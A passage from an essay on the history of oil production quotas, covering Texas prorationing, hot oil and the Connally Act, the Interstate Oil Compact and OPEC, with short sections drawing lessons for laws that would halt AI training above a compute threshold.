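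By the late 1950s there was a large surplus. The commission set the allowable for July 1957 at 13 days, which Time called the biggest production cut in Texas history. For March 1958 it went down to nine days, the lowest it had ever set. Independent producers blamed imports. Texas Business Review gives the number of producing days in each year, from which the percentages below follow:

| Year | Producing days | Share of the year |
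|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 171 | 47% |
| 1958 | 122 | 33% |
| 1959 | 123 | 34% |
| 1960 | 101 | 28% |
| 1961 | 104 | 28% |
| 1962 | 97 | 27% |

The Texas Observer (1982) reports that Texas wells averaged about 15 barrels a day in the 1960s, although many could have produced hundreds or thousands.

This spare capacity was useful during the Middle East crisis of July 1967, when the commission met the heads of the main oil companies and raised the state's allowable to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day.

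By March 1972 the spare capacity was gone, and on March 16 the commission set the factor for April at 100 per cent. U.S. oil output had peaked in 1970, and buyers now wanted all the oil that Texas wells could supply under their scheduled maximums, so the limit based on demand no longer reduced production.

Even then, the scheduled maximums limited how fast owners could produce. Two weeks later, the commission excluded the East Texas field from the increase until it had studied the matter further.

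The factor stayed at 100 per cent until November 1976, when the commission cut it to 99. Its chairman said the aim was to show the federal government the need for energy conservation and more domestic drilling. The cut reduced output by only 7,500 barrels a day. Since a one-point cut affects only wells producing at their limit, those wells must have produced about 750,000 barrels a day, and the quota no longer limited the state's other wells.

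### The current statute and the 2020 request

Texas never repealed the power to limit oil output to market demand. As Sidley Austin explains, the Natural Resources Code still defines waste to include production above reasonable market demand, and lets the commission determine that demand and divide the permitted output. But the commission may not limit output on this ground in a field that produces less than 10,000 barrels a day in total. A court can also strike down an order that is arbitrary or not reasonably related to preventing waste or protecting owners' rights in a shared reservoir.

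In early 2020 the coronavirus pandemic sharply reduced demand for fuel, just after Saudi Arabia, Russia and U.S. producers had increased their output. On March 30 two Texas producers, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked the commission to hold a market-demand hearing and limit production from May. McGinnis Lochridge's *Railroad Commission of Texas Decision on Prorating Oil Production* (2020) describes a ten-hour online meeting on April 14, at which dozens of speakers argued for and against a quota. The proposal was a 20 per cent cut, according to Reform Austin's *Texas Railroad Commission Abandons Proposal to Cut Oil Production*.

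The case for a quota was much the same as in 1931. Pioneer and Parsley argued that the commission had the authority to decide whether waste was occurring or about to occur, and to limit production to prevent it. On April 20 the price of a U.S. crude contract for May delivery fell below zero, so sellers were paying buyers to take oil.

Sidley Austin had warned that a quota could make companies miss minimum volumes they had promised to pipeline operators, breach the terms of their loans or put their drilling leases at risk. Wayne Christian, the commission's chairman, wanted companies rather than the government to decide how much to cut. Another commissioner, Christi Craddick, asked for legal advice on whether an order could cover the whole state or had to be made field by field, and whether it could exclude marginal wells and small operators.

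The third commissioner, Ryan Sitton, favoured a quota, but only if others cut production too. Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas regulators steer clear of mandating oil production cuts* reports that Sitton wanted the commission to at least try to determine market demand and waste, even if no cuts followed. On May 5 Christian and Craddick outvoted him and dismissed the request.

All three commissioners agreed that cuts in Texas alone would not significantly affect world production, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Prorationing in Texas Is Out* (2020). This seems the strongest argument against the proposed cuts. In the early 1960s Texas produced nearly 38 per cent of U.S. oil, and the federal government limited imports. In 2020 Texas producers sold into a world market, where foreign producers could replace much of the oil Texas held back.

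The physical-waste argument was also weaker in 2020 than in 1931, when surplus oil went into open pits. The commission's statement on the vote, *Christian Votes No on Proration* (2020), reports that 19 refineries and 70 pipeline operators still had room for about 71 million barrels. At the same meeting, the commission made it easier to store more oil underground.

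## Stopping oil produced above the quota: Panama Refining and the Connally Hot Oil Act

A quota limits output only if owners obey it. In February 1932 the Railroad Commission of Texas set the limit in East Texas at 75 barrels a day for each well. Owners who kept to it helped support the price, and a neighbour who ignored it could sell far more oil at that price. People in the industry used the name "hot oil" for oil produced or shipped in breach of a state quota.

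### How producers hid the oil

Some producers installed a by-pass, a hidden pipe that carried oil around the point where the state measured it. In the trial record that went to the Supreme Court in *Panama Refining Company et al. vs. A. D. Ryan* (1934), federal officials described one they had uncovered on a lease belonging to A. F. Anding, who owned two East Texas wells. They said it let him avoid taxes as well as the quota. Anding complained that they had cut his pipeline, which they denied.

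Producers still had to sell the oil they hid, and officials called refineries the chief outlet for illegal oil. Small refineries stood close to the wells, and pipes often connected them directly. One by-pass that investigators listed in May 1933 could send oil to any of seven refineries. Once a refinery had turned crude into gasoline, an inspector looking at a tank car could not tell whether the crude had been produced within a quota.

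The officials also had trouble finding out who owned a well. They complained that titles passed rapidly back and forth among newly formed companies, some of them temporary.

Texas had required production reports since September 1932, and more elaborate ones from East Texas since February 1933. In May 1933 the legislature passed a law to make measurements and reports more accurate and to penalize anyone who blocked an inspection. The need for such a law suggests that producers had not been reporting honestly.

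According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Hot Oil*, many inspectors took bribes to ignore violations, and operators with shotguns met others at the wells. In 1932 court injunctions suspended all 19 of the Railroad Commission's quota orders, leaving inspectors little to enforce for much of that year. The violence got worse in 1933. Saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times in March alone, according to the Texas State Library.

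Nobody knew exactly how much hot oil there was because producers hid it. Trade estimates for East Texas in late February 1933 ranged from about 90,000 to 150,000 barrels a day. By comparison, the February 1932 order had allowed the whole field about 325,000. In November 1933 the federal officials claimed illegal production of hundreds of thousands of barrels a day, but they were defending a lawsuit and had reason to stress the problem's size. A year later, TIME's *Boiling Oil* put the flow at 100,000 barrels a day or more.

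### Why Texas could not follow the oil across its border

By the officials' count, 82 per cent of East Texas production left the state as crude or refined products. Texas could punish producers who exceeded the quota, but its inspectors had no authority in Louisiana or Illinois, and buyers there did not have to obey the Railroad Commission.

A Texas ban on shipping hot oil to other states would have been open to challenge under the Commerce Clause, because *Champlin* had approved only limits on production.

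Other states had their own reasons to want federal help. Hot oil undersold legal oil, partly because its sellers often paid no tax on it. Government lawyers argued that cheap oil from new fields was forcing owners elsewhere to abandon old pumping wells.

### Section 9(c) of the National Industrial Recovery Act

In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, a broad law meant to revive industry during the Depression. Section 9(c) authorised the President to ban interstate and foreign shipments of oil produced above the amount a state allowed, and of products made from that oil. Violators faced a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

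President Franklin Roosevelt imposed the ban on July 11 in a one-sentence order. Three days later he put Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, in charge of enforcing it. Ickes required producers, buyers, shippers and refiners to file monthly sworn statements about their oil and to keep their books open to federal inspectors.

The Panama Refining Company owned a refinery in the East Texas field but no wells. In October 1933 it and Anding sued to stop the inspections and reports. The defendants included J. Howard Marshall, who had co-written the 1933 study that favoured planned oil production and by then worked for the Attorney General. A group of producers, including the Amazon Petroleum Corporation, sued separately. A federal trial judge ruled for the companies but an appeals court ruled for the government, and both cases went to the Supreme Court.

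### The missing quota clause

The Amazon producers also challenged the petroleum code, a set of rules for the industry that Roosevelt had approved under another part of the Act. Under the code, federal officials estimated national demand and recommended each oil state's share. One clause made it a federal offence for a producer to exceed a state quota, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day.

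An executive order of September 13, 1933, had deleted that clause before the producers sued, but the government had not given proper public notice. Producers, prosecutors and judges kept relying on the original text, and the trial judge issued an injunction against enforcing the deleted clause.

Roosevelt restored the clause in September 1934, and the government admitted that it could not prosecute Texas producers for exceeding their quotas before then. The Supreme Court declined to rule on either version, so it decided the case on section 9(c).

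### The ruling in Panama Refining

On January 7, 1935, the Supreme Court held section 9(c) unconstitutional in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, by a vote of eight to one. The majority relied on the non-delegation rule, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else. Congress may let officials work out details and establish facts, but it has to decide the basic policy itself.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes found that section 9(c) set no policy on shipping hot oil, gave the President no standard to follow, and did not require him to find any particular facts before acting. The President could ban the shipments or allow them as he pleased, and anyone who disobeyed a ban committed a crime.

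The government argued that the Act's opening section supplied the standard. But that section listed many goals, including removing obstructions to interstate commerce, conserving natural resources, and making the fullest use of industry's capacity. A President could have cited the list as easily to allow shipments of hot oil as to ban them.

Roosevelt's order was also defective because it gave no reasons. Hughes wrote that even if the Act's opening section set conditions for a ban, the President had to find that those conditions existed and say so.

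According to Levy, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* was the first case in which the Court struck down an act of Congress for improperly delegating legislative power. The Court assumed, without deciding, that Congress could itself ban shipments of oil produced above the quota, so Congress was free to try.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter, agreed that the Act had to give the President a standard but thought it did. He read section 9(c) as letting the President ban hot oil when this would advance the goals in the Act's opening section. Those goals included preventing unfair competition and conserving natural resources, and hot oil undermined both by letting lawbreakers undersell honest producers and by wasting oil. Cardozo also stressed that the power was narrow, since the President could choose when to act but Congress had already specified the product, the kind of shipment and the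 remedy.

Congress also had a practical reason to leave the timing open, because in June 1933 nobody knew how many states would adopt valid quotas or how widely producers would break them. Cardozo noted that Congress had given presidents similar choices since 1794, when it let George Washington impose an embargo on shipping if public safety required it.

Cardozo seems right that the President had little freedom, because he could only turn one specified ban on or off. But Cardozo had to read the standard into section 9(c). Other sections of the Act told the President to act when doing so would carry out the Act's policy, and section 9(c) lacked even that phrase. Better drafting might have saved the section, though the majority would still have required Roosevelt to justify his order.

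### The Connally Act

Congress replaced section 9(c) in less than seven weeks. In the Connally Hot Oil Act of February 22, 1935, named after Senator Tom Connally of Texas, Congress itself made the decision that section 9(c) had left to the President. The Act's central sentence, as printed in the U.S. Code (2006), prohibits shipping "contraband oil" out of the state where it was produced.

Contraband oil means oil that someone produced, transported or took out of storage in excess of what state law allowed. It includes any product made from such oil and applies even if only part of the oil was illegal. A refiner could therefore no longer make hot oil lawful by turning it into gasoline or mixing it with legal crude.

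Under the new law the ban applied automatically, but the President had to suspend it if he found that too little oil was moving between states to meet demand and that this was burdening interstate commerce. The suspension would last until the shortage ended. This gave buyers some protection if the oil states set their quotas too low. Roosevelt delegated his other powers under the Act to the Secretary of the Interior but kept the power to suspend the ban.

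The Act also let the President require a certificate of clearance for oil leaving a particular area. A federal board had to issue the certificate if it found that the oil was not contraband. The board could refuse only after offering the applicant a hearing, and the applicant then had 30 days to ask a federal court to review the refusal. The court had to accept the board's findings of fact if evidence supported them.

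Where certificates were required, shipping oil across state lines without one was illegal, even if the oil had been produced within the quota. Inspectors could now stop a tank car of gasoline if it had no certificate, without first tracing the gasoline back to a hidden pipe.

A knowing violation carried a fine of up to $2,000, six months in prison, or both. The government could also seize the oil, which could cost a large shipper more than the fine. Railroads and pipelines had good reason to check certificates. A carrier that refused oil without a required certificate was not liable for damages, and one that accepted oil with an apparently valid certificate could not be punished unless it had reason to suspect fraud.

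Ickes had already tried a similar system under section 9(c). By late 1934, no one could accept East Texas oil for interstate shipment without a "tender" certifying that it was legal. That requirement needed a new legal basis after *Panama Refining*, and the Connally Act provided one. An executive order of March 1, 1935, set up Federal Tender Board No. 1 in Kilgore. According to the National Archives, the board processed requests to ship oil and worked closely with the Railroad Commission to inspect wells and identify violators. In 1941 the board's territory grew beyond East Texas, and it soon had offices in Louisiana and elsewhere in Texas.

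The courts enforced the new law. In *United States v. Powers* (1939), the Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue violations from before the Act's original expiry date, which Congress had since extended. In *Hurley v. Federal Tender Board No. 1*, a federal appeals court held that the ban covered even hot oil that a state had confiscated. According to records of a U.S. House hearing, this ruling made an amendment necessary. In 1966, Congress exempted oil that a state had lawfully taken.

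The Act was originally temporary, but Congress extended it twice and later repealed the expiry date. The ban remains in the U.S. Code under *Interstate Transportation of Petroleum Products*.

### State quotas with a federal border

The Connally Act let each state decide how much oil could be produced there. By 1937 five states with 73 per cent of national output were limiting production, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Interstate Shipment of Petroleum and Its Products*. The committee described the federal law as simply supporting the policy of each state. When Texas changed its monthly allowable, the amount of oil that counted as contraband also changed, without a new act of Congress.

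This arrangement also avoided the question, still open in 1935, of whether the Constitution allowed Congress to regulate oil production directly. The federal ban applied only to shipments across state lines. Texas still had to police hot oil sold within the state, and the ban did not cover oil from a state that set no quota. The Interstate Oil Compact, formed the same year, gave states a way to coordinate their policies.

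Federal enforcement depended on a valid state order. Panama Refining and Anding had argued that the Texas quotas were void because the Railroad Commission had adopted a number from Ickes without hearing evidence. A producer could raise the same kind of objection after 1935, because oil is contraband only if it exceeds what state law validly allows.

### The non-delegation rule today

*Panama Refining* is still good law, but its limit on delegating legislative power has rarely mattered since. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The other case, *Schechter Poultry*, ended the Recovery Act's industry codes a few months after the Court struck down section 9(c).

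The Court declined to revive the rule in June 2025. Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much telecommunications companies must pay to support affordable phone and internet service. Challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit or a rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the majority kept the lenient test that courts have long used, which asks whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle". To meet this test, Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power.

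The challengers lost by six votes to three. The Court accepted a private company's role in helping to run the scheme because the company gave only non-binding advice and the FCC made the decisions (SCOTUSblog, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, 2025). In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court to look beyond the intelligible-principle test in future cases (Howe and Shemtob, *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*, 2025).

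### Delegation and a halt to AI training

A federal law that let the President stop AI training whenever he chose, with no stated purpose or conditions, would repeat the mistake in section 9(c). Congress could avoid it fairly easily by naming the danger it wanted to prevent and the facts an agency must find before ordering a halt. This would probably be enough under the 2025 ruling. The agency should then publish its findings, which Roosevelt did not do.

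The Connally Act suggests an even safer design. Congress could itself ban training above a stated number of FLOP and let an agency suspend the ban if it finds that specified safety conditions are met. However, a fixed number can become outdated. If Congress wants an agency to adjust the ceiling, it should say what the agency must consider. It should also not give an association of frontier developers the final decision, since the private company in the FCC case could only advise.

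Congress could copy the oil arrangement more closely by letting states set training limits and banning interstate sales of access to models trained beyond those limits. But hot oil had to travel in pipelines and tank cars, whose operators could refuse oil that lacked a certificate. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in secret, so officials could more easily check the computing equipment before training begins than stop the finished model at a border.

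## Coordinating quotas among governments: the Interstate Oil Compact and OPEC

The Connally Act barred oil produced above a state's quota from interstate trade, but each state still chose its own quota. If Texas cut its quota and Oklahoma raised its own by the same amount, every barrel would be legal and the national supply would not change.

### Why a quota fails when other producers expand

The Department of the Interior summarised a committee's warning that new production in one state could leave another state's cuts "automatically offset and nullified". The committee concluded that each state's regulators had to consider the whole country's oil industry.

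In this invented example, state A produces 400,000 barrels a day, other states produce 600,000, and each 1 per cent fall in total supply raises the price by 4 per cent.

| | Total barrels a day | Price | A's daily revenue | Others' daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 1,000,000 | $1.00 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| A cuts 100,000 and others hold steady | 900,000 | $1.40 | $420,000 | $840,000 |
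| A cuts 100,000 and others add 60,000 | 960,000 | $1.16 | $348,000 | $765,600 |

If the others keep their output steady, A gains a little from its quota and they gain much more. If they replace 60 per cent of the oil A withholds, A earns less than it did with no quota, at least until it sells the oil it saved. The others would earn more as a group by keeping their output steady, but each small producer among them gains by pumping more. Economists call this replacement of restricted output "leakage".

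Leakage defeats a quota meant to support the price, but it matters less for one meant to prevent physical waste, because slower pumping protects the pressure in a Texas reservoir whatever Oklahoma does. A state might still hesitate to conserve its oil if its producers would lose customers to a less careful neighbour, so states had a reason to coordinate whichever aim they had.

### Oklahoma wants stable prices and Texas refuses

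The U.S. Constitution bars states from making compacts with one another without the consent of Congress. TIME's *Conservation Roundabout* reports that the Hoover administration, wanting to restrain oil output, noticed this clause and planned to send an official to the governors of the largest oil states. The idea stalled in the early 1930s because the industry then favoured federal intervention, according to *About Us*, a history by the IOGCC, the commission that the Interstate Oil Compact later created.

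E. W. Marland, who had founded an oil company before going into politics, revived the idea of an interstate oil compact. In December 1934, as governor-elect of Oklahoma, he met the governor of Kansas and James Allred, the governor-elect of Texas. Marland wanted an interstate body that would estimate demand, divide it among the states and stabilise the price. Allred would accept only an agreement to prevent physical waste.

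Texas was by far the largest producer, so a compact without it would have been almost useless. The version that state representatives signed in Dallas on February 16, 1935, followed Allred's position. In *Legislative Messages of Hon. James V. Allred, Governor of Texas 1935-1939*, he urged his legislature to ratify it and described its aim as conservation "without price fixing, the creation or perpetuation of monopoly or regimentation".

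Allred also pointed out that Congress was considering its own oil legislation and that prompt action by the states would influence it. Congress then dropped a more controversial bill and approved the compact in a short resolution, which President Roosevelt signed on August 27. Harold Ickes, who ran federal oil policy, publicly doubted that interstate compacts would work.

### The terms of the compact

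The resolution of the U.S. Congress (1935) reproduces all eight articles of the compact. Each member state agreed to have laws against specified kinds of physical waste, such as flooding an oil-bearing layer with water or using up a reservoir's pressure inefficiently. Each also agreed to deny hot oil "access to commerce".

Under Article V, the compact's purpose is not to authorize the states to limit production "for the purpose of stabilizing or fixing the price thereof", so a state could not cite the compact as authority for a price-fixing scheme. But Article V did not repeal any state's own law, and another article preserved the states' existing authority. Texas could therefore go on limiting output to market demand under its 1932 statute.

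The compact created the Interstate Oil Compact Commission, with one representative from each state. The commission could study waste and recommend that states coordinate their regulation, but the states could reject its advice. A recommendation needed votes from a majority of the states present and from states with a majority of the production, so the largest producing states had more say.

The Interstate Oil Compact set no quotas. A state that broke its promises owed the others nothing, and any state could leave on 60 days' notice. By August 1935, New Mexico, Kansas, Oklahoma, Illinois, Colorado and Texas had ratified it. California had signed it in Dallas but had not ratified it.

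Congress at first consented for only two years, and it reserved the right to change or repeal its consent. It renewed the consent for a few years at a time until it made the compact permanent in 1979.

### How the states moved together

The compact did not give states quotas, but the U.S. Bureau of Mines' monthly forecasts of demand for each state's crude served much the same purpose. If every state limited its output to its forecast, their combined output would match national demand without the states promising each other anything.

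In the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Interstate Compact on Oil and Gas* (1967), an Interior Department official testified that the commission met twice a year and could only make suggestions to its members. Member states chose whether to contribute to its expenses. At the meetings, state officials could still learn what other states were doing and compare their rules.

The third element was the Connally Act, whose ban on hot oil gave states more reason to follow the federal forecast.

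### Illinois and California

This coordination worked only among states that limited output. Illinois had ratified the compact but had no law limiting production to market demand. A drilling boom there raised annual output from less than 5 million barrels in 1936 to nearly 150 million in 1940, and the new wells were much closer to Midwestern refineries than those in Texas were.

In August 1939 large buyers cut the price of crude. Texas then closed its wells for about two weeks, and Oklahoma, Kansas, Louisiana, Arkansas and New Mexico closed theirs too. The buyers soon restored the price. The need to protect reservoirs is an unlikely explanation for six states closing their wells at the same time.

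California's producers limited output through voluntary programmes, and the state's voters rejected compulsory quotas in 1932 and 1939. California was one of the three largest oil states, but distance kept most of its oil out of the markets that Texas and Oklahoma served. Illinois producers did more damage to the quota states because they sold to the same customers.

### A cartel or a conservation forum?

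The commission's defenders emphasise how little power it had. *Making a Difference*, the IOGCC's official history, credits the compact's success to state leaders whose main concern was minimising waste. Representative Hale Boggs of Louisiana told the House committee in 1967 that the compact had saved more than 15 billion barrels of oil, but did not explain how anyone had separated the compact's effect from that of the states' own laws.

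Some economic historians describe the arrangement as a cartel. Libecap (1989), in *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, treats the state quotas, federal forecasts and Connally Act as parts of one system for controlling supply. On this view, the compact's lack of quotas matters little because the other parts controlled supply.

Congress worried about this possibility, and from 1955 it required the U.S. Attorney General to report each year on whether the states' activities under the compact were consistent with Article V. The check was rather loose in practice. At the April 1967 hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Torbert Macdonald, complained that a report due the previous September had not arrived. When a witness cited the Justice Department's past "blessings" instead, Macdonald said he would be "more interested in their report". The department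 meanwhile asked to report only once every four years, partly because it might have to describe practices it was also investigating.

Attorney General Ramsey Clark finally sent the report on August 15, about two weeks before the compact was due to expire. He had found no evidence that the states were colluding, and noted that their quota decisions varied. A staff memorandum attached to the report, printed in the record of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, gave several reasons why an agreement would have been difficult. The states sold to different buyers and had different local needs, each wanted a larger share of the market, and none could compel a company to buy its oil.

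But the same memorandum concluded that the regulatory system allowed higher prices than would normally have prevailed without it. Texas regulators considered national stocks and supply from all sources, which made the state's output the "national balance wheel". Kansas acted more directly in 1960, when it closed 40 fields because a small refiner had substantially cut the price it offered there.

The two findings are compatible. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also distinguishes between firms that agree to limit output and firms that watch one another and act alike. The states could align their quotas by using a public forecast, without a secret agreement, so Clark's finding that they had not colluded does not show that consumers paid a competitive price. The commission seems to have been mostly a forum, but it belonged to a wider system that had some of the effects of a cartel.

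Nobody in that system took clear responsibility for the price. According to the memorandum, the states said they made no real effort to consider how their quotas affected it and left the matter to federal agencies. The main federal safeguard was the duty to suspend the Connally Act during a shortage. But a suspension would have disrupted the whole industry to correct what might be a modest price rise, and no president had ever ordered one.

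### Imports and the federal quotas of 1959 to 1973

By the 1950s, the main gap in the state quotas was foreign oil. Venezuela and the Middle East could produce crude more cheaply than the United States, and no American state could limit their output. When imports replaced Texas oil, the Railroad Commission had to choose between lowering the allowable and accepting a lower price.

The federal government first tried persuasion. In 1955 a cabinet committee recommended action if imports rose substantially above their 1954 share, which was just under 10 per cent of total supply. Officials urged companies to hold imports down, and in 1957 a formal but voluntary programme gave each importer a quota. The government later added some pressure by buying products only from companies that complied.

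On March 10, 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower made the limits mandatory under a statute that let the President restrict imports that threatened national security. The argument was that cheap foreign oil would shrink the domestic industry, which the country might need in a war.

The government divided the permitted imports among refiners on a sliding scale that favoured small ones. A refiner could not sell its quota oil but could swap it for domestic oil. An inland refinery could therefore profit from cheap foreign crude without receiving any, by swapping it with a coastal refinery.

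State production quotas and federal import quotas reinforced each other. Without import limits, foreign oil would have replaced the oil that state quotas kept off the market. The President ordered officials to watch for price increases and judge whether national security required them, but the order included no automatic remedy. The programme lasted until April 1973, when President Richard Nixon replaced the quotas with import fees. By then Texas wells were producing at 100 per cent of their scheduled maximums, and the country needed the foreign oil.

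### OPEC borrows from Texas

Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, a Venezuelan politician, studied the Texas Railroad Commission while in exile in the United States. He became Venezuela's oil minister in 1959, the year the American import quotas took effect, and wanted the exporting countries to limit output together as Texas producers did. In August 1960 a large American oil company cut the price on which it calculated its payments to Middle Eastern governments, and other companies did the same. The next month Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in Baghdad.

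The members did not adopt Pérez Alfonzo's plan at once. They first demanded that the companies restore the old price, and a joint production programme in the mid-1960s failed. During the 1970s they mainly set prices. They adopted formal quotas in March 1982, after high prices had reduced demand and encouraged production elsewhere, much as Texas quotas had encouraged drilling in Illinois.

Saudi Arabia was soon in the position that Texas had held within the United States. Other members exceeded their quotas, and Saudi Arabia cut its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in mid-1985 to hold up the price. It then stopped protecting the other members and tried to win back customers. The price of oil fell by more than half within months.

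OPEC's ministers set quotas by unanimous agreement, so any member can block a proposal. More recent agreements start from a baseline, which is an estimate of how much each country can produce, and subtract an agreed cut. The baseline works like a Texas well's scheduled maximum. If everyone must cut by 10 per cent, a country with a baseline of 4 million barrels a day may produce 3.6 million. If it can persuade the others that its baseline should be 4.5 million, it may produce 4.05 million and avoid the cut altogether.

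OPEC differs from Texas mainly in enforcement. It relies on outside estimates of each member's production and sometimes asks countries that exceeded their quotas to compensate with later cuts. It cannot fine a government or seize its oil, and no importing country stops a tanker for carrying oil produced above an OPEC quota.

### Do the quotas restrain OPEC's members?

Griffin (1985), in *OPEC Behavior*, tested whether members behaved like a cartel, using quarterly data from 1971 to 1983. For each country he estimated an equation of roughly this form:

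**log(country's output) = a + b × log(price) + c × log(other members' output)**

A competitive producer should respond to the price and ignore the other members' output. If a country always keeps the same share of OPEC's total, its output should move one for one with the others' output. Griffin found that a looser version of this sharing, in which a country's output rises and falls with the others' but not necessarily one for one, fitted all eleven OPEC countries he studied. The competitive model did better for most of the producers outside OPEC.

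This is evidence of coordination, but the outputs of several countries can also rise and fall together because they serve the same customers. Most of Griffin's data also predate the formal quotas. Smith (2005), in *Inscrutable OPEC?*, showed that many of the usual tests have little power to tell one kind of behaviour from another. He tested how far changes in one member's output offset changes in another's, and concluded that OPEC's members cooperated more than independent rivals would, but much less than the members of a smoothly run cartel.

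Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, was more sceptical. He compared production with quotas from 1982 to 2009 and found that OPEC exceeded its commitments 96 per cent of the time. He also found no sign that joining OPEC led countries to produce less.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't show whether quotas reduce production, because a country that produces 10 per cent above its quota might have produced 30 per cent more without one. Colgan's comparison of countries before and after they joined addresses that question more directly, although few countries joined in those years and the largest producers were founding members. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that members routinely break their quotas and much weaker evidence about how much they would produce without them. Saudi Arabia made large cuts in the early 1980s, but one country's willingness to cut doesn't show that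 the quotas constrained every member.

### Membership and quotas in late 2026

Since 2016 OPEC has coordinated with Russia and other exporters in a larger group called OPEC+. The wider membership reduced leakage but made agreement harder. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC earlier in 2026, and OPEC now has 11 members. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, describes years of growing tension before the exit.

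Iraq has been pressing for a larger quota. In June, *OPEC faces new turmoil as Iraq considers exit over oil quotas* (The News International, 2026) reported that a senior official would not rule out leaving OPEC, with the government short of money because of the war involving Iran. On November 30, *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (The National, 2026) reported that Baghdad wanted a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day. The oil ministry then denied any plan to freeze or end Iraq's membership, according to *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (EconoTimes, 2026).

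OPEC+ was due to settle new baselines at a meeting on November 29. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that it postponed the decision to June 6, 2027, or earlier if market conditions allow. Seven of the largest producers, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, had kept their targets unchanged since September and announced none for 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). Johnston's *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (2026) notes that the group did not explicitly extend the existing targets either, and that cuts from October 2022 technically remain in force.

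The quotas as a whole currently restrain output very little. An analyst at Rystad Energy, an energy research firm, told reporters that OPEC+ would enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allow. The war has disrupted exports from the Gulf, and most members there were pumping below their targets in the autumn, as EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026) reports. Compliance figures would make OPEC+ look unusually disciplined this year, even though many members could not reach their quotas.

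### Why American courts dismissed claims against OPEC

In 1978 a labour union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its member countries, arguing that the Sherman Act applied to them as it would to private companies.

In *International Association of Machinists v. OPEC* (1979), a federal trial court in California dismissed a union's antitrust suit against OPEC and its member countries. It held that the union had no valid way to serve OPEC itself. The member countries had sovereign immunity, which generally protects foreign governments from suit in American courts except over commercial activity. The court said that the countries were deciding how to use their own natural resources, which is an act of government, even though selling oil looks commercial. It also held that a foreign state was not a "person" that the union could sue under the Sherman Act.

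In 1981, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, the act of state doctrine. Under this doctrine, American courts decline to judge the official acts of foreign governments where doing so could interfere with foreign policy. The court thought that an order on how much oil several countries should produce would have that effect.

Suing the companies instead has not solved the problem. In *Spectrum Stores v. Citgo* (2011), fuel retailers accused oil companies, some owned by OPEC governments, of joining a conspiracy to limit output. Another federal appeals court dismissed the claims because deciding them would have required it to judge the governments' production policies.

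Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed to change this through the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act, or NOPEC. The bills would make it illegal under the Sherman Act for foreign states to act together to limit oil or gas production or fix prices, where this affects the American market. They would remove sovereign immunity and the act of state doctrine as defences. Only the Attorney General could sue, so the executive branch would still decide whether to bring a case.

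The House of Representatives passed versions in 2007 and 2008. The Senate voted 70 to 23 in June 2007 to add one to an energy bill, but Congress dropped it before the bill became law. A Senate committee approved another version in 2022. Supporters argue that governments selling a product should follow the same rules as other sellers. Opponents fear that oil exporters would retaliate against American companies, or that other countries would copy the law and use it against the United States. A court would also have trouble enforcing a judgment against a country that refused to pump more oil.

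American policy on joint quotas has also been inconsistent. In April 2020, after the pandemic had reduced demand, President Donald Trump helped broker an OPEC+ agreement to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day. NOPEC would let the same executive branch decide whether to prosecute such agreements.

### A training halt that several governments adopt

A halt to AI training, like a quota that supports prices, depends heavily on what other governments do. If California halted training above a certain number of FLOP and Texas did not, a developer could rent computers in Texas, and foreign developers could carry on. California would bear the economic cost without removing the danger. Training might shift elsewhere more slowly than oil production does, because large data centres take time to build, but a company that already has them in several states could move a training run quickly.

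States could respond with a compact. Courts require the consent of Congress mainly for agreements that could increase state power at the federal government's expense, but states would be taking a risk if they agreed to restrain a national industry without that consent. Once Congress consents to a compact on a subject it could regulate itself, the compact has the force of federal law.

The oil compact's terms would be too weak for an AI compact. A state could leave on 60 days' notice, at the very time when its local developers stood to gain most from the absence of competitors. An effective AI compact would need a common compute ceiling, shared inspection and a penalty for states that violated the compact. It would also need a fixed way to measure compute, because a state or country that wants more room has a reason to dispute the measurement, just as Iraq has a reason to seek a higher baseline.

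American antitrust law would pose little threat to an agreement between national governments to halt AI training. *Machinists* suggests that a court would not judge a halt that a foreign government ordered within its own territory, and the NOPEC bills cover only oil, gas and petroleum products. Getting governments to keep their promises when they would gain by breaking them is a harder problem, and OPEC has never solved it.

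## What the oil quotas cost and what they achieved

In the early 1960s American crude sold for nearly $3 a barrel, but Texas wells subject to the quota ran for only about 100 days a year. Economists who studied the system found it very expensive. Much of the expense arose because states divided production limits among wells in a way that held back cheaper wells while more expensive ones kept producing.

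### The same oil at a higher cost

In this invented example, buyers want 100,000 barrels a day. One field has free-flowing wells that could supply all of it for $1 a barrel. Another has many small old wells that can pump 40,000 barrels a day for $2.50 a barrel. If the small wells are exempt from the quota, the cheap field is allowed to produce only the remaining 60,000.

| | Cheap field | Expensive field | Daily cost |
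|---|---|---|---|
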